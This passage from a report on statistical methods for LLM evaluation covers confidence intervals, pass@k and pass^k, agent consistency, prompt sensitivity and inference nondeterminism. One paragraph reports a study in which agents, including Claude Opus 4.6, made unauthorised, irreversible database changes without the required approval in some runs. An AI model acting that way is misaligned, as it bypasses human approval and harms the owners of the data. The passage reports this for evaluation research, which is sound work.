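All the intervals so far assume that average scores follow a normal distribution. The central limit theorem (CLT) makes this a good approximation for large tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that it fails for many specialised tests, which have only tens or hundreds of questions. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often for smaller tests.

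The usual standard error formula is unreliable for strict scores on long outputs, because each batch gives only one result and the results are often all failures. If none of 20 batches is perfect, the formula gives a standard error of √(0 × 1/20) = 0, as if the model could never produce a perfect batch. But a model with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 20 batches 12% of the time.

An exact upper limit is the success rate p at which 20 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^20 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. Two-sided 95% intervals are slightly wider because they leave only 2.5% on each side.

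| Method | 95% interval for 0 successes in 20 batches |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 16.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 0% to 16.8% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.1% to 16.1% |

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval for independent pass-or-fail results because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. The Bayesian interval comes from a beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures, and standard statistical software can compute it.

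These intervals also assume that the 20 batches are independent. Twenty runs of one batch show how reliably the model handles that batch but give little information about others. For clustered items in small tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered standard errors were too small, while a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model gave intervals of the right width. F1 isn't a simple average, so they simulate plausible counts of right, wrong and missing items, compute F1 for each simulation, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

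Miller's clustered standard errors are a reasonable choice for item accuracy over hundreds of batches. The Wilson interval is safer for the share of perfect outputs among a few dozen batches, at least when each batch has been run once.

### Mean, best of k, pass@k and pass^k

If a model processes each batch several times, the evaluator can combine the results in several ways. The mean over runs is the success rate that a user can expect from a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. For a batch that succeeds with probability p in each independent run,

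pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

The evaluator computes these for each batch and then averages over batches. Two models with the same mean can have very different results.

| Score | Every batch succeeds half of the time | Half of the batches always succeed, half never do |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over runs | 50% | 50% |
| Pass@5 | 97% | 50% |
| Pass^5 | 3% | 50% |

If c of n runs of a batch succeeded, the usual estimate of pass@k is the fraction of possible selections of k runs that include at least one success, or 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The estimate of pass^k is the fraction of selections in which every run succeeded, or C(c, k)/C(n, k). With three successes in five runs, pass@2 is 90% and pass^2 is 30%. Squaring the observed success rate of 60% would give 36%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

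Pass@k supports a claim about what a system can do if someone can recognise a success. It suits formal proofs, where a program can check every attempt, but not tables, because a user without the reference usually can't tell which of five tables is perfect. Pass^k supports a claim about reliability, for example that a company can run the same monthly report k times without a failure.

Best of k is the item-level counterpart of pass@k. The evaluator keeps the highest F1 among k runs of each task, which again assumes that someone can pick out the best output. Some researchers instead report the run with the highest average over the whole test. Readers can't conclude anything useful about future outputs from that average, because it rises with the number of runs even if the model stays the same.

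In *Web2BigTable*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that a system of cooperating agents got 38.5% of WideSearch tables entirely right, with a row F1 of 63.5% and an item F1 of 80.1%, all averaged over four runs. The success rate is far above the 5.1% of the best system in 2025 and almost twice that of people working alone. The item F1 is also a stronger result than SearchOS's 80.3%, because SearchOS's score was the best of three runs rather than an average.

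Even so, a mean of 38.5% doesn't show how dependable the system is. The mean would be the same whether the same 77 of the 200 tables were right in every run or all 200 were right in some runs and wrong in others. Pass^4 would distinguish these cases, and Huang and colleagues could compute it from the runs they already have.

Repeated runs matter even more for rare, serious errors. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, had agents work in simulated company databases and compared the contents before and after each run to find unauthorised, irreversible changes. On a task that required approval before an irreversible change, Claude Opus 4.6 made the change without approval in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run would show no error 84% of the time, and an evaluator would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

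Across the 13 combinations of model and task that caused damage in the first part of the study, a single run missed the problem 80% of the time on average. In a follow-up with other models, the figure was 58% across only five combinations. The models ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some variation between runs was expected.

### How consistent are current agents?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of repeated runs. It covers agents, which use tools over many steps, and tests 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web browsing and files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the study used only the 26 of its 50 tasks that an earlier audit had found free of errors.

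Each model did every task five times. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each task, and in other tests they made tools fail or changed the format of the data. They measured the consistency of outcomes as the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.04 if three succeed and two fail.

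Consistency was low for all models, including the newest. Over 24 months of releases, reliability averaged across several measures improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, but models differed widely in how much rewording the task affected them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more.

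Some of that pattern could come from the score itself, which treats a task that always fails as perfectly consistent, so a weak model that fails most tasks every time would score well. The small number of runs also matters. With five runs per task, a model that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0. Reports therefore need to show consistency next to accuracy. Pass^k is easier to interpret because consistent failure scores zero.

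The measure of prompt robustness has a similar limitation. It divides accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals and caps the result at 1. If rewording turns 10% of tasks from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right, the ratio is still 1, but a flip rate would show that a fifth of the outcomes changed.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting and ran with the providers' defaults, so some of the variation comes from ordinary sampling. They also used only one agent program per benchmark. The tasks are quite different from filling in a table, so the study supports running tests repeatedly more than it supports any particular size of error bar on batch-level outputs.

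### Prompt wording

Earlier research found that trivial changes to a prompt could have large effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites accuracy differences of up to 76 points between prompts with the same meaning but different separators, capitalization or spacing. For Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model, the best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. Another study cited in the paper, with 20 models and 39 tasks, found that rewording the prompt could also change which model ranked higher.

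Newer evidence suggests that the problem is smaller for strong models, at least on short answers. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that larger models within a series were less sensitive to the prompt on a set of science questions, and that adding one worked example reduced sensitivity substantially. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), eight models answered 1,037 multiple-choice questions from a US law school admission test with no special prompt, with instructions to act as an expert, or with a prescribed format. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the three conditions, and the strongest models scored 97–99% in each.

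A model that is almost always right has little room to vary, so the law school result may reflect easy questions more than robust models. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) tested 132,000 prompt variants and likewise found that high-scoring prompts had less variable results. For the smaller models, the law school study found no significant effect but couldn't show that the prompts were equivalent.

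A table also leaves many more decisions to the prompt than a single-letter multiple-choice answer does, such as whether to include empty rows or how to write dates. The old gaps of 45 or 76 points are a poor guide to current models, but the results of Rabanser and colleagues are recent enough to justify trying several wordings.

### Different outputs at temperature zero

At temperature zero, a model picks the most probable token at each step, so the same request should always produce the same text. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described a test in which Qwen3-235B received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 distinct texts. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New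 York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). A server processes requests from many users together in a batch (unrelated to putting several items in one prompt), and the batch's size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the text after it can then change too.

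Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change raised the processing time from 26 to 42 seconds. *LLM-42* (2026) gives a reason providers rarely make this change. In its example, a server handling 11 requests lost 56% of its speed when one of them required repeatable output, because the other ten had to use the slower calculations too.

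Caching can have a similar effect. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on multi-step tasks, one request at a time, with and without reusing the cached beginning of the prompt. Reuse changed the output in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and in 82.5% with weights compressed to 4 bits. Without reuse, repeated runs produced identical outputs. In a separate test on school mathematics, reuse changed some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. Evaluators who cache the instructions should therefore record that setting.

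The choice of software can affect a model's score more than repeated runs suggest. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested five open models on four benchmarks with six programs for running language models, at temperature zero and on the same hardware. On school mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% with one program and 61.9% with another. That gap of 16.6 points was the largest among the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and the median was about 3.3 points.

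Most of these scores outside the factual question benchmark didn't vary between 12 runs with different random seeds. An evaluator who repeated the test 12 times with one program would have found no variation and missed the gap between programs. Pape and colleagues trace the gaps partly to rounding and partly to different default settings, which users can correct. They also looked at 35,000 machine learning papers and found that researchers rarely name the program they used.

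These results come from open models with at most 30 billion parameters, and the effect depends on the model. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) compared three smaller models and found average differences of at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 for one, but up to 0.055 for another.

Numerical precision also affects how much scores vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a standard deviation of up to nine points in accuracy on AIME 2024, a short set of competition problems, across 12 combinations of hardware and server batch size. The variation almost disappeared when calculations used 32 bits instead of 16.

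According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), rounding has a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Labels for clear items should therefore rarely change, while free text and labels for ambiguous items change more often. Long outputs contain many tokens, so two runs will often differ somewhere even if they agree on nearly every record. Comparing the runs record by record measures stability much better than checking whether the texts are identical.

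### Summarising several configurations

Suppose an evaluator tries five prompts and gets accuracies between 86% and 92%. Unlike a confidence interval, which gets narrower with more data, this range gets wider as the evaluator tries more prompts, because each new one could be the best or worst so far. If scores follow a normal distribution, the range averages 2.3 standard deviations for five configurations and 3.7 for 20. The range also depends on which prompts the evaluator thought of, and because all five scores come from the same test items, an unusually easy or hard set could raise or lower them all.

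An interval for the average over configurations makes sense if the evaluator draws them at random from a defined set. Drawing at random is easy for item order, since a program can shuffle the items, but harder for prompts, because nobody has a list of all the reasonable ones.

| Summary | Use | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Expected score for a typical configuration | Hides bad configurations |
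| Range | Shows how much the tested choices mattered | Grows with the number of configurations |
| Quantile, such as the 10th percentile | Score that most configurations reach | Needs many configurations |
| Worst case | Warning for users who can't choose the configuration | Covers only what was tested |
| Variance components | Show which source matters most | Need a planned experiment |

Estimating quantiles and worst cases takes more configurations than most researchers try. To be 95% sure that the worst configuration tested falls in the bottom tenth of all configurations, an evaluator must test 29 chosen at random. With five, the chance is 41%.

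Variance components are more useful for planning. Suppose the standard deviation of scores is two points between prompts and one point between runs of the same prompt. If the evaluator can run the test ten times, using one prompt for all ten runs gives an estimate for a typical prompt with a standard error of √(2² + 1²/10), or about 2.0 points. Running each of five prompts twice reduces it to √(2²/5 + 1²/10), or about 0.9. Neither choice reduces the 2.7 points of uncertainty from having only 40 batches.

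### Choosing the best configuration

The highest of several scores is usually too high, because it is partly due to luck. Suppose ten configurations all have a true accuracy of 90%, and each score has a standard error of 2.7 points. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 94% on average. Testing them all on the same items correlates their errors and makes the effect smaller, but with a correlation of 0.5 the best would still score about 93%.

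The evaluator should therefore choose the configuration on one set of batches and report its score on another. The same applies to choosing a batch size, a number of votes or a rule for repairing broken JSON. If a team reports the best of ten prompts for its own model and a single prompt for a competitor's, the comparison favours its own model even if the two are equally good.

The two sets also have to come from different sources. In a first version of the analysis, Qiu split the mathematics templates at random within each level of difficulty. Most of the original questions behind the smaller set, used to estimate ρ, also appeared in the other set in easier or harder versions. This made one of the methods look more accurate than it did when the sets shared no original questions. For invoices, pages from the same document or supplier should stay in the same set.

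### A sample results table

The following results are invented. A model extracts data from 1,000 invoices, in 40 batches of 25 except in the last row, which has ten batches of 100. Every configuration runs three times on the same invoices. An output is perfect if all of its records are right after normalisation. Edit similarity is calculated on the raw text, with the edit distance divided by the length of the longer text. The numbers in brackets are standard errors in percentage points, clustered by batch.

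| Configuration | Perfect outputs, mean of 3 runs | Batches perfect in all 3 runs | Records right | Edit similarity | Records that differ from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.5% (7.0) | 16 of 40 | 90.0% (2.7) | 0.984 | 2.1% between its own runs |
| Reworded prompt | 50.8% (7.1) | 15 of 40 | 89.6% (2.7) | 0.937 | 5.8% |
| Items reshuffled into new batches | 54.2% (7.0) | 17 of 40 | 90.3% (2.7) | 0.985 | 6.4% |
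| Different software | 44.2% (6.9) | 12 of 40 | 87.9% (3.0) | 0.981 | 7.0% |
| 100 invoices per batch | 23.3% (11.2) | 1 of 10 | 88.4% (5.5) | 0.982 | 8.1% |

Below such a table, the researchers should list the exact model version and date, the full text of both prompts, the temperature and output limit, the name and version of each program, the numerical precision, the hardware, and whether caching was on. They should also report how many outputs a program couldn't read and state that they counted these as failures.

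The reworded prompt has the lowest edit similarity but almost the same accuracy as the baseline. In this example, the new wording led the model to write "1,200" instead of "1200", and normalisation removes the comma before the other scores are calculated. The share of perfect outputs is much lower with 100 invoices per batch, but a perfect output there needs four times as many correct records, so this row isn't directly comparable with the others. Its standard errors are also rough because they come from only ten batches.

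The different software lowers record accuracy by 2.1 points. Both configurations processed the same batches, so the evaluator should compare them batch by batch rather than judge the difference against their separate standard errors of 2.7 and 3.0 points. If the standard error of the difference is 0.9 points, the 95% interval for the loss runs from 0.3 to 3.9 points, and the software probably makes the results worse.
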